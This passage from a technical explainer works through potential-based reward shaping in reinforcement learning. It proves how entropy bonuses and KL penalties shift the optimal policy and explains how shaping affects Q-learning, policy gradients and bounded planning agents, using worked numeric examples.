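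Forbes and colleagues' alternative keeps the bonus but corrects it for individual actions, using separate critics for the base reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the policy's average under the base reward, but the bonus makes it look at least as good, the method cuts the bonus. If the action is at least as good as the average but the bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus. For example, a policy might be worth 12 from some state, with 10 from base reward and 2 from bonuses. An action with a base value of 9, an immediate bonus of 4 and discounted later bonuses of 1 would total 14. The method would reduce the immediate bonus to just under 2, bringing the total to just under 12.

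The corrected bonus is not potential-based, and its total can depend on what the agent does. The proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those that can't be improved by changing one action in one state. Early in training, the estimates are poor. A variant that phased in the correction gradually did best in Montezuma's Revenge and was the only version to beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). Unlike potential-based shaping, the method also doesn't preserve the differences in value between policies.

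### Checking a term that is called potential-based

Papers and codebases sometimes use the name for any reward based on a difference in progress. The following checks show whether the guarantee applies:

1. The code pays the whole difference, whether positive or negative. Clipping rewards afterwards can break the cancellation. In the row of four positions with γ = 1, the shaping rewards on the way to the goal are 3, 3, 3 and −9, which sum to 0. If the code clips each of them to between −1 and 1, they sum to 2.
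2. The discount in the shaping term is the one the agent uses.
3. The potential is 0 in every terminal state. At a time limit, it is 0 if the return stops there, and keeps its ordinary value if a critic estimates the rest.
4. The potential depends only on the state, or also on time with the same number used on arrival and departure. If it depends on the action, the agent adds the current potential back when choosing. If it depends on the policy or its value estimates, the paper gives a separate proof and the experiments meet its conditions.
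5. If the guarantee relies on fading, the run continues long enough after the weight reaches 0.

If the potential depends only on the state, you can also test the implementation numerically by adding up the discounted shaping rewards in each of several complete episodes, including bad ones, from the same starting state. Every total should equal −Φ(s₀). If the totals differ between episodes, the implementation is not potential-based.

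## Proofs that entropy bonuses and KL penalties change the optimal policy

A shaping term that passes these checks preserves the optimal policies of the signal it is added to. Often that signal also contains an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, which generally does not preserve the optimal policies of the base reward. In both cases the new optimum has an exact formula, so one can calculate how far it is from the original.

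### The optimum with an entropy bonus

Take a single choice among actions with values Q(a). Without an entropy bonus, the agent should always pick the best one. With a bonus of weight α, it should choose the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

The second part is α times the entropy. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the calculation needs a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero then gives

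Q(a) − α (log π(a) + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(a) is Q(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Putting it back into the objective gives the most the agent can obtain, called the soft value:

V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

Suppose two actions each end the task, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with 0.9. With α = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and with α = 1 only 52% of the time. Further training would not raise these percentages, because each is optimal for the objective the agent is trained on.

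The formulas also hold for tasks with many steps, as Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, prove. The action value then includes the soft value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum in place of the ordinary one, and it becomes the ordinary equation as α goes to zero. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) extends the approach to a wider class of regularization terms.

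Soft values include later entropy, so the optimal policy can favour states that lead to many acceptable options. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. One room offers a single action worth 1.0. The other offers ten actions worth 0.8 each, so its soft value is 0.8 + 0.1 × log 10 = 1.03. The optimal policy enters the room with ten actions 57% of the time, even though the other room offers a higher base reward. For any α below about 0.087, the room with one action has the higher soft value.

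The effect can be much larger when the agent controls the length of the episode. On a grid with four moves, an agent that wanders at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 per step, or a discounted total of about 13.9 with γ = 0.99. If the only base reward is 1 for reaching a goal that ends the episode, the optimal policy is to wander and avoid the goal. Adding a constant to every reward in an episodic task causes the same problem.

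### Entropy in later steps and entropy in the current step

Not every entropy bonus works this way. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm of the same name, whose critic learns soft values, so entropy in later states counts as future reward. The paper contrasts this with methods such as PPO, which use entropy only as a regularizer. These methods usually add a term for the current step's entropy to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and compute advantages from the other rewards alone. The bonus makes the agent's choice more random in each state it visits, but does not reward it for reaching states where it can act randomly later.

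With the bonus in the loss, training settles on a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is now the policy's ordinary action value. The rooms are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the agent enters the room with the single better action 88% of the time, compared with 43% when later entropy counts. On the grid, the agent no longer gains anything by wandering.

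The same α can therefore give opposite preferences in two implementations. Readers can work out the optimum from a reported "entropy coefficient" of 0.1 only if the paper also specifies which kind of coefficient it is.

### The scale of the base reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not affect the optimal policies unless there is an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy depend on the ratio of the rewards to the bonus's coefficient α. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that larger rewards tend to make the optimal policy less random.

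Doubling the rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 while keeping α at 0.1 raises the probability of the better action from 73% to 88%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.995%. Doubling the rewards also reverses the preference between the two rooms. Their soft values become 2.0 and 1.6 + 0.23 = 1.83, so the agent now enters the room with the single action 85% of the time.

Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving α. Code that rescales rewards during training, for example by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread, therefore keeps changing the optimal policy. Two runs with the same base reward and α may be training towards different policies if they scale the reward differently.

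### The optimum with a KL penalty

For a language model, let r(y) be the reward for a complete answer y. With a KL penalty of weight β, the model should maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Define a target policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

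where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so the target is the only optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π\*). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

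Suppose the reference model hedges in 90% of its answers and answers directly in the other 10%. The base reward is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a hedge. At β = 0.5, hedging has a weight of 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9 and a direct answer has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74, so the optimal policy still hedges 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the weight of a direct answer is about 2,203, and the optimal policy hedges less than 0.1% of the time.

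The reward reduced the model's hedging from 90% of answers to 55%, though someone who saw only the trained model might suspect that the reward encouraged hedging. The remaining hedging comes from the reference model, through the KL penalty. With no penalty, the optimal policy would never hedge, and with a reference model that hedged half the time, it would hedge in 12% of answers at β = 0.5.

Behaviours that the reward does not measure also come from the reference model. If two answers have the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor exp(r/β), so their relative frequency does not change. For example, if the reference model's direct answers are polite three times as often as they are curt, and the reward does not depend on tone, the optimal policy keeps that three-to-one ratio at every β above zero. An answer that the reference model never gives remains impossible,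 however high its reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that, in the limit of a vanishing penalty, the optimal policy maximises the reward only among the answers that the reference model can produce.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and implementations often charge the penalty at each token. This leads to the same optimum. In *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025), the optimal probability of each token is

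π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

where Q and V are soft values that include later penalties. Without discounting, Q is the token's reward plus the V of the longer text. When one multiplies these probabilities over a whole answer, the values in between cancel, much as potentials do. What remains is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), divided by a constant.

An entropy bonus is almost the same as a KL penalty with a reference policy that chooses uniformly among n actions. The KL divergence is then log n minus the entropy, so the two terms differ by α log n per step when both have weight α. This difference caused both odd results above. With a KL penalty towards uniform choice, the room with ten actions is worth 0.8 again and wandering on the grid earns nothing. The difference has no effect if every state offers the same number of actions and all episodes have the same length.

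### Why shaping remains safe inside both problems

Adding a potential-based term to a reward with an entropy bonus or KL penalty does not change the optimal policy any further. Shaping lowers the base return of every policy by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The entropy and KL terms depend on the policy's probabilities and the states it visits, and shaping changes neither for a given policy. The total return of every policy therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the same policy remains optimal.

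The Bellman equation gives the same result for each action. Write the soft value with a KL penalty as

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

For an entropy bonus, replace β with α and leave out π_ref. If every Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), the factor exp(−Φ(s)/β) comes out of the sum and V(s) falls by Φ(s) too. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Q(s, a) = E[ R + γV(s′) ] then gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( V(s′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

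This is the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and for γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution. The optimal policy depends on Q − V, and Φ(s) cancels in that difference. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for any reference policy that gives every action some probability, which covers both entropy bonuses and KL penalties. The paper adds that the values of non-optimal policies shift by the same amount, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies here as well.

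The two rooms can be used to check this. If the room with ten actions has a potential of 5, everything else has a potential of 0, and γ = 1, then entering the room earns 5 and each action inside is worth 0.8 − 5 = −4.2. The room's soft value is −4.2 + 0.23 = −3.97, so going in is worth 5 − 3.97 = 1.03, the same as without shaping. The conditions on terminal states and discounts still apply. If the entropy bonus is only in the loss, the policy that training settles on is also unchanged, because shaping lowers all the ordinary action values in a state equally.

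However, a designer has less freedom to change the reward without changing the optimal policy than in the ordinary problem. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, so even a penalty for driving off a cliff changes it, though probably for the better. The softmax result of Skalse and colleagues implies that, even in a single known environment, a reward change must have the potential form to preserve this policy, unless it leaves every action's expected reward the same.

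The soft values of one task can also serve as the potential for another. Adamczyk and colleagues solved a maze with a goal in one corner and used the resulting values to shape the reward for reaching the opposite corner. Repeated Bellman updates converged faster with shaping in every maze they tried, and the difference was larger in bigger mazes. The updates used the maze's known rules and rewards, so the experiment does not show how much shaping would help an agent that learns from its own experience.

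### Why the entropy and KL terms have no potential

In the choice between rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, both actions end the task, so a potential-based term must add the same amount to both. The entropy bonus adds −α log π(a) to each action's reward. At the optimum for α = 0.1, this is 0.03 for the better action and 0.13 for the worse one. Both totals are then 1.03, so the agent gains nothing by shifting probability between the actions. The amounts added also change with the policy, so no fixed function of the state could produce them.

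One can split the KL term into two parts:

−β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = −β log π(a | s) + β log π_ref(a | s)

The first part is an entropy bonus of weight β, and the second is a fixed extra reward for actions with high probability under the reference model. In the hedging example at β = 0.5, hedging gets 0.5 × log 9 = 1.10 more from the second part than a direct answer. The direct answer's base reward is only 1 higher, so the optimal policy hedges slightly more often than not. At β = 0.1, hedging gets only 0.22 more from the second part.

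This split makes it hard to attribute a trained model's behaviour to the reward or the reference model. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that one can change the reference policy and keep the same optimum by adjusting the reward. At β = 0.5, a model that hedges 55% of the time could be optimal for the reward above and a reference model that hedges 90% of the time, or for a reward that is 0.10 higher for hedging and a neutral reference model. The base reward discourages hedging in the first case and encourages it in the second, but one cannot tell which case holds by observing the trained model without also knowing the reference model and β.

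In text generation with γ = 1, the second part has the form of potential-based shaping but doesn't meet the proof's requirement that the potential be 0 at the end of an answer. Its potential Φ is β times the log probability that the reference model gives to the text so far, so adding a token changes Φ by exactly β log π_ref(a | s). A finished answer y then has potential β log π_ref(y), which differs between answers, so the total reward from this part depends on which answer the model gives.

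A recent method for training on human preferences has the same gap. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds up differences in a learned potential over the tokens of an answer and claims that this keeps the optimal policy. In the proof sketch, Chu concludes that the policy cannot affect the sum because the sum depends only on the first and last states. However, the last state is the finished answer, which the policy determines. The argument works only if every finished answer has a potential of 0, which the construction does not ensure.

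### Reasons for wanting a different optimum

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties may still be useful even though they change the optimal policy, because the base reward is often only an estimate of what people want, and the policy that maximises it exactly may be fragile. Haarnoja and colleagues cite Ziebart (2010) for the claim that maximum-entropy policies are robust to errors in models and estimates. Adamczyk and colleagues cite Eysenbach and Levine (2022) for the claim that such policies are robust to changes in the rewards and in how the environment behaves.

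The one-step case shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose an opponent who knows the policy can lower the reward of each action a by δ(a), provided that α log Σ exp(δ(a)/α) is at most ε. By the same rearrangement as for the KL penalty, the largest average loss the opponent can cause is ε − α × entropy. The policy's worst-case reward is therefore

E[ r ] + α × entropy − ε

so the policy that is optimal with the entropy bonus also has the best worst case. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the opponent can take almost 0.5 from one action or about 0.43 from both. Always choosing the first action guarantees about 0.50, while choosing it 73% of the time guarantees 0.53. The gain is small, and it depends on the opponent having this particular budget. A designer who expects some other kind of error cannot rely on this calculation.

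In a single choice among n actions, the bonus can make the optimal policy give up at most α log n of base reward, because always taking the best action remains an option. For the two actions at α = 0.1, the limit is 0.069 and the actual loss is 0.027. When the bonus also rewards entropy at later steps, the limit grows to α log n / (1 − γ). This is 13.9 for the grid, which does not rule out the optimal policy giving up a goal worth 1.

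Korbak and co-authors (2022) proposed interpreting the KL penalty as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π\* does the same, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the hedging example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of hedging. At β = 0.5, the reward counts as evidence of strength exp(2) = 7.4 for a direct answer, so the odds become 9 to 7.4, or 55% hedging. In this interpretation, π\* is the intended result of training. Maximising the reward alone would discard the prior, and a model that always gave the same top-scoring answer would be optimal.

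This is a good reason to use the penalty, but it does not determine how large β should be. Whoever sets β has to decide how much of the reference model's behaviour to keep, because the reward does not determine which value is right. The same reward counts as evidence of strength 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

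## What theory says about learning before convergence

Before an agent reaches an optimum, the effect of potential-based shaping on learning depends on the algorithm. The invariance theorem doesn't describe this stage, but other results do. In tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting with different initial Q-values. In policy-gradient training with exact gradients, it has no effect.

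### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents that each keep a table of value estimates, one for every state and action. One agent receives shaping rewards with potential Φ and starts with the table Q₀. The other receives only the base reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both agents learn from the same sequence of experiences, the unshaped agent's table Q′(s, a) always equals the shaped agent's table Q(s, a) plus Φ(s).

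The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start. Suppose it is true before a move from s to s′ with base reward r. The shaped agent then corrects its entry by η times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the unshaped agent corrects its entry by η times

r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Now replace Q′ with Q + Φ in the second expression. Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and −Q′(s, a) becomes −Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The two expressions are then equal. Both entries move by the same amount, and the gap between them is still Φ(s). (The potential of a terminal state has to be 0 here too.)

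In the row of four positions with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the first forward move from the second position gives the shaped agent a reward of 1.94 and raises its estimate for that move from 0 to 0.194. The unshaped agent's estimate for the same move starts at 3 and rises by the same amount, 0.1 × (−1 + 0.99 × 6 − 3) = 0.194, to 3.194.

The agents also choose their actions with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of greedy choice, greedy choice with occasional random actions, and softmax choice. The probabilities could differ under a rule that picked actions in proportion to their estimates. With estimates of 10 and 5, such a rule would choose the better action 67% of the time, but adding a potential of 10 to both would reduce this to 57%.

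Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and related methods that learn from differences between successive estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that the result holds for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

Within these limits, the potential works like an initial guess at each state's value, which experience gradually overwrites. With η = 0.1, the estimate for an action that ends the episode keeps 35% of its initial error after 10 tries and 0.5% after 50. Estimates for actions with later consequences take longer to correct because they depend on other estimates that are also still wrong, and the estimate for an action the agent never tries doesn't change. If training stops early, the agent's preferences among actions can therefore come partly from the potential.

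### Which moves a potential encourages at first

The starting value Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so it doesn't favour any of them directly. A preference appears when the agent tries an action and its estimate goes up or down. Müller and Kudenko work out the condition for the first such update. If the agent receives the shaped reward R′ and every entry of its table still has the value Q_init, the update moves the entry towards R′ + γQ_init. The estimate therefore rises if

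R′ + γQ_init > Q_init, or R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init

and falls if R′ is below this threshold. A greedy agent repeats an action whose estimate has risen. If the estimate has fallen, the agent tries the other actions in that state first.

A potential that increases toward the goal can still fail this test. In the same row with smaller potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, forward moves that don't reach the goal bring a shaped reward of about −0.5, and backward moves bring about −1.5. If the estimates start at 0, the threshold is 0 and both estimates fall, so the agent has to try going back in each position before it learns that going forward is better. If the estimates start at −100, the threshold is −1, so the estimate for a forward move rises the first time the agent makes one.

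Designers can't easily choose the starting estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state adds 100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1 to each reward within an episode. Forward moves then yield roughly +0.5 and backward moves roughly −0.5. The shift changes the agent's next moves but not the optimal policies.

The shift causes a problem at the end of an episode, where the potential must remain 0. Suppose the first position also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of −1. With the shifted potential, an agent that falls through it immediately receives 99. Riding to the goal is worth about 194 with the same potential, so the optimal policy still avoids the trapdoor, but an agent that finds the trapdoor first may use it for a long time. Müller and Kudenko warn that their method is less suited to tasks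 with short episodes or important differences between terminal states.

They find two further limits on what a potential can encourage:

- The potential can't be too large next to the goal. If reaching the goal pays 1, every other move pays 0 and the estimates start at 0, a state next to the goal with a potential of 5 gives a shaped reward of 1 − 5 = −4 for the final step. The agent's first success would make it less likely to repeat that step.
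- With a continuous positive potential, very small improvements bring a penalty. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 50, the potential has to rise by more than about 0.5 for the shaping reward to be positive.

The optimal value function V\* is often described as the ideal potential. In the row of four positions, it gave the best moves a shaped reward of 0 and the others a negative one. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for expected rewards in any task, and concludes that the potential is optimal for learning efficiency. Under Müller and Kudenko's condition, however, efficiency also depends on the agent's initial estimates. If they start above 0, the first update lowers the estimate even for a best action, and the agent still has to try the alternatives. If they start far below 0, a bad action's estimate may rise first, and a greedy agent will then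 repeat that action. Although the best actions have the highest expected shaped reward, the agent doesn't know in advance that this maximum is 0.

The starting level of the estimates partly determines whether exploration is thorough or directed. Wiewiora cites results by Koenig and Simmons (1996) on goal-directed tasks. If the estimates start below their optimal values, finding the goal even once may take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they start above their optimal values and the environment is deterministic, the time is polynomial. High estimates make the agent try everything, regardless of the potential. Low estimates let it commit early to a promising direction, which saves time if the potential is right but can waste a lot of it if the potential is wrong.

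### A tie between two exits

Preferences that form early can last even when the agent reaches an optimal policy. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a left door and a right door. Each door leads to a room with an exit worth 1, and there are no other rewards. The agent uses Q-learning with γ = 1 and η = 0.5, and all estimates start at 0. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random.

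Without shaping, the first trip through a door changes only the estimate for that room's exit, because going through the door gives no reward and the room's estimate is still 0. The agent then chooses a door at random again. Once it enters a room whose exit it has already used, the estimate for that room's door rises to 0.25, and the agent chooses that door from then on. By symmetry, it settles on each exit in half of all runs.

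If the left room now has a potential of 0.5 and everything else has a potential of 0, an agent that goes left first immediately receives 0.5. Its estimate for the left door rises to 0.25, and it never tries the right door. If it goes right first, its estimate for the right door stays at 0, so its second choice is also random. It then keeps using whichever door it chooses, even the right door, because it already knows the right exit. The agent therefore ends up using the left exit in ½ + ½ × ½ = 75% of runs.

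Both policies earn 1 and both are optimal, consistent with the theorem. But shaping raised the share of runs in which the agent goes left from 50% to 75%. If the runs are repeated without the potential, using the same random choices in each episode, a third of those that went left now go right, so the potential is why the agent went left in that third.

*EvIL* (2024), a paper on imitation learning, expresses the common view that, in theory, potential-based shaping affects only the speed of convergence and not the value of the final policy. This is correct about the value, but two policies of equal value can behave differently. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) goes further and says that shaped policies converge to the same optimal policy as the unshaped one, but when a task has several optimal policies, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the set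 of them unchanged.

More exploration would weaken the effect, because an agent that kept trying both doors would eventually estimate the value of each at 1 and have no lasting reason to prefer either. Greedy agents that explore little, or stop exploring early, are more likely to keep the first good solution they find.

### Why exact policy gradients ignore the potential

Policy-gradient methods reinforce actions according to their advantages, which shaping does not change for any policy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives this result and uses it to analyse how to estimate advantages.

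The equality holds throughout training. Suppose two runs start from the same policy parameters, use the same step size and compute the gradient exactly, but only one includes potential-based shaping. Their first gradients are equal, so they reach the same policy after the first step. Their second gradients are then equal too, and so on, so the runs have the same policy after any number of steps. Under these conditions, the choice of potential neither speeds up nor slows down learning.

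In the hall, an exact policy-gradient agent that starts by choosing each door half the time would keep doing so. With shaping, the left door gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and 0.5 at the exit, while the right door gives 0 immediately and 1 at the exit. Both rewards total 1, so both doors have an advantage of 0.

This result is stronger than policy invariance for attributing a behaviour to the base reward, because it covers policies that are far from optimal. It holds for whatever policy the network currently represents, even if the network is too small to represent an optimal one. However, an exact gradient is an average over all possible trajectories, so real runs estimate it from samples, usually with a critic.

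### Where differences enter a real run

Even without a critic, shaping changes how much the gradient varies from sample to sample. Suppose an agent in state s chooses equally often between two final actions worth 1 and 0, and uses the return as its estimate of the advantage. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both returns. The table shows the resulting contribution to the gradient for the log-odds of the better action:

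| Potential of the state | Sample of the better action | Sample of the worse action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

The average update is the same for every potential, but a potential of 0.5 removes the noise and a potential of 10 makes it very large. With a step size of 0.1 and a potential of 10, if an agent happens to try the better action first, its probability of choosing that action again falls from 50% to 39%. These errors average out over many samples, but in the meantime the agent acts differently and so collects different experience.

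A critic can remove this noise, but has to learn the potential first. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, includes a proof for PPO. If the shaped run's critic is lower than the unshaped run's critic by exactly Φ(s) in every state, the estimated advantages are the same for each sample. However, the critics in both runs normally start at about the same values. If the shaped critic has so far learned only a share c of the shift, each one-step advantage still contains

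(1 − c) [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

A new critic has not yet learned to offset the shaping reward (c = 0), so the reward counts in full. The effect fades as the critic learns, as it does in Q-learning. One-step advantages are the same as in an unshaped run whose critic started with values higher by Φ. This early effect probably helps explain why Khabibullaev and Dandekar's PPO agents learned at different speeds with different potentials.

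How much a wrong critic matters also depends on how far ahead the estimate looks. PPO usually uses the generalized advantage estimate of Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the one-step error δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is now the critic's estimate, and adds up later errors with decreasing weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the critic's estimates of later states cancel, leaving the discounted return minus V(s_t), and the gradient is correct on average however bad the critic is. A lower λ reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error if the critic is inaccurate. If the critic has not yet reacted to the shaping rewards, they add

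−Φ(s_t) + γ(1 − λ) [Φ(s_{t+1}) + γλ Φ(s_{t+2}) + (γλ)² Φ(s_{t+3}) + …]

to the estimate. The term −Φ(s_t) is the same for all actions in s_t, so it affects only the noise. The rest rewards the agent for reaching states with a high potential soon, whether or not they lead anywhere. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an action that leads to states with a potential higher by 1 for the next 20 steps gains about 0.59. This is again a mismatch of discounts, since the shaping term uses γ but the estimate discounts by γλ. Schulman and colleagues in fact interpret their whole method as shaping with the critic as the potential, followed by a steeper discount.

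Many implementations then rescale the advantages in each batch so that their standard deviation is 1, and group normalization in language-model training likewise divides by a measure of spread. Suppose the base reward gives advantages of +1 and −1 equally often, and shaping adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is about 3.2, so rescaling shrinks the base reward's part to about ±0.3. PPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy, so an advantage of 5 may have no more effect than an advantage of 1. As a result, positive and negative errors that would cancel in a plain average can leave a net change.

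The last difference arises when a critic can't represent the values it has to learn. Suppose a critic can't tell two states apart, so it must give them the same value. If both have a base value of 5, it can be exactly right without shaping. With potentials of 0 and 4, the shaped values are 5 and 1, and its best single estimate, 3, is wrong by 2 in each state. More training won't remove this error. A potential can also help such a critic. If the base values are 5 and 1, potentials of 5 and 1 reduce both shaped values to 0, which the critic can represent exactly. Wiewiora suggested in 2003 that shaping might help agents with a restricted state representation in this way, but left the analysis to later work.

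### How much exploration a good guess can save

Proofs that shaping speeds up learning are much rarer than proofs that it preserves optimal policies. *A Unified Framework* describes an early account by Laud and DeJong (2003), who explain the speedup in terms of the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If this number is small, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task.

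Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove a more detailed result for UCBVI-Shaped, a variant of the UCBVI algorithm. UCBVI estimates the value of each action, adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and chooses the action with the highest total. The shaped version also receives a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state. It uses Ṽ(s) to scale the bonuses and caps its value estimates at B × Ṽ(s), where B is a factor of at least 1.

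The cut-off allows the agent to ignore parts of the task. If the guess puts an upper bound on an action's value that is below the state's true optimal value, the action cannot be best. The agent stops taking it after a number of tries that grows with (B × the largest Ṽ)² / Δ², where Δ is the gap between this bound and the optimal value. It also stops visiting states that it can reach only through such actions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the guess correctly points right, it soon stops visiting the left half.

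Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the optimal policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their upper bound is proportional to

H × B × (largest Ṽ) × √(remaining states × actions × T)

where H is the length of an episode. A standard bound without shaping has H² in place of the first three factors and counts all the states. Halving the states lowers the main term by about 29%. The change in the other factors can be much larger. If episodes last 100 steps and contain at most one reward of 1, no state is worth more than 1. With B = 1.5 and a guess that never exceeds the true value, B × Ṽ is at most 1.5, compared with 100 in the standard bound. These figures compare worst-case limits, and the saving in an actual run may be quite different.

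The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the algorithm knows the reward function, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can keep a table of states, and no state appears at two different times in an episode. Most importantly, it assumes that the true optimal value of every state is at most B × Ṽ(s). If Ṽ is too low by more than a factor of B on the best route, the cut-off can make the agent abandon that route. Gupta and colleagues propose a way to select B from a list of candidates during training.

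They also tested the method in small mazes, where it greatly reduced exploration when half the maze was irrelevant and helped much less when there was only a single corridor. They made the guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so these tests measure the benefit of a good guess but not the difficulty of finding one. UCBVI-Shaped never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so neither the theorem nor the tests show how fast an ordinary agent with potential-based shaping learns.

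*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) comes closer to ordinary practice. The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead an agent has to search to find the best next action if it judges everything after those steps by random play. The paper reports that this measure accurately predicted how potential-based shaping changed the amount of experience that PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) needed, and that an alternative measure did worse for PPO. This empirical finding offers a way to judge a potential by how difficult the shaped task is instead of by how sensible the potential looks.

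### Agents that cannot reach the optimum

Some agents would not find an optimal policy however long they trained, because they can't look far enough ahead or can't observe what they need. When an agent plans H steps ahead, the intermediate potentials cancel, so potential-based shaping adds γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) to the return of each plan. Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that this is equivalent to stopping the search at some depth and adding a score for the final position, as chess programs have long done.

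An agent that plans two moves ahead from the start of the row of four positions can't plan as far as the goal. Under the base reward, with γ = 0.99, every two-move plan has the same return, −1.99. With the potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, going forward twice returns 3.89 and going forward and back returns −1.99, so the agent moves towards the goal. Shaping has greatly changed the agent's behaviour without changing the optimal policy.

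Potential-based shaping can't correct every planning limitation. It adds the same amount to any two plans of equal length that start and end in the same states, whatever happens in between. If a planner computes its averages exactly and errs only by stopping too soon, using V\* as the potential corrects the error completely. But many planners also estimate the averages from samples, which causes errors at every depth. A general reward can depend on each step of the plan, so it can compensate for errors that no potential can correct.

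*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) had earlier tested rewards without the potential form. A simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared elsewhere. The base reward was 1 for each worm, and the added reward favoured actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. A search chose the weights for the two rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms.

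A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could find any worm, and no added reward improved on the base reward. With less foresight, the added reward helped, and in some cases it made up for two steps of planning depth. In another version, the bird could plan as far as it liked but could see a worm only when it was in the same place:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.0000086 |
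| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best combination of both rewards | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The bird did far worse with the base reward alone than if it had moved at random. The best combination gave the added reward a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The added reward's larger weight helps explain why the bird searched constantly, but the base reward also contributed, because the search over weights had chosen that combination for the number of worms it brought in.

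## Experiments in gridworlds and simulated robots

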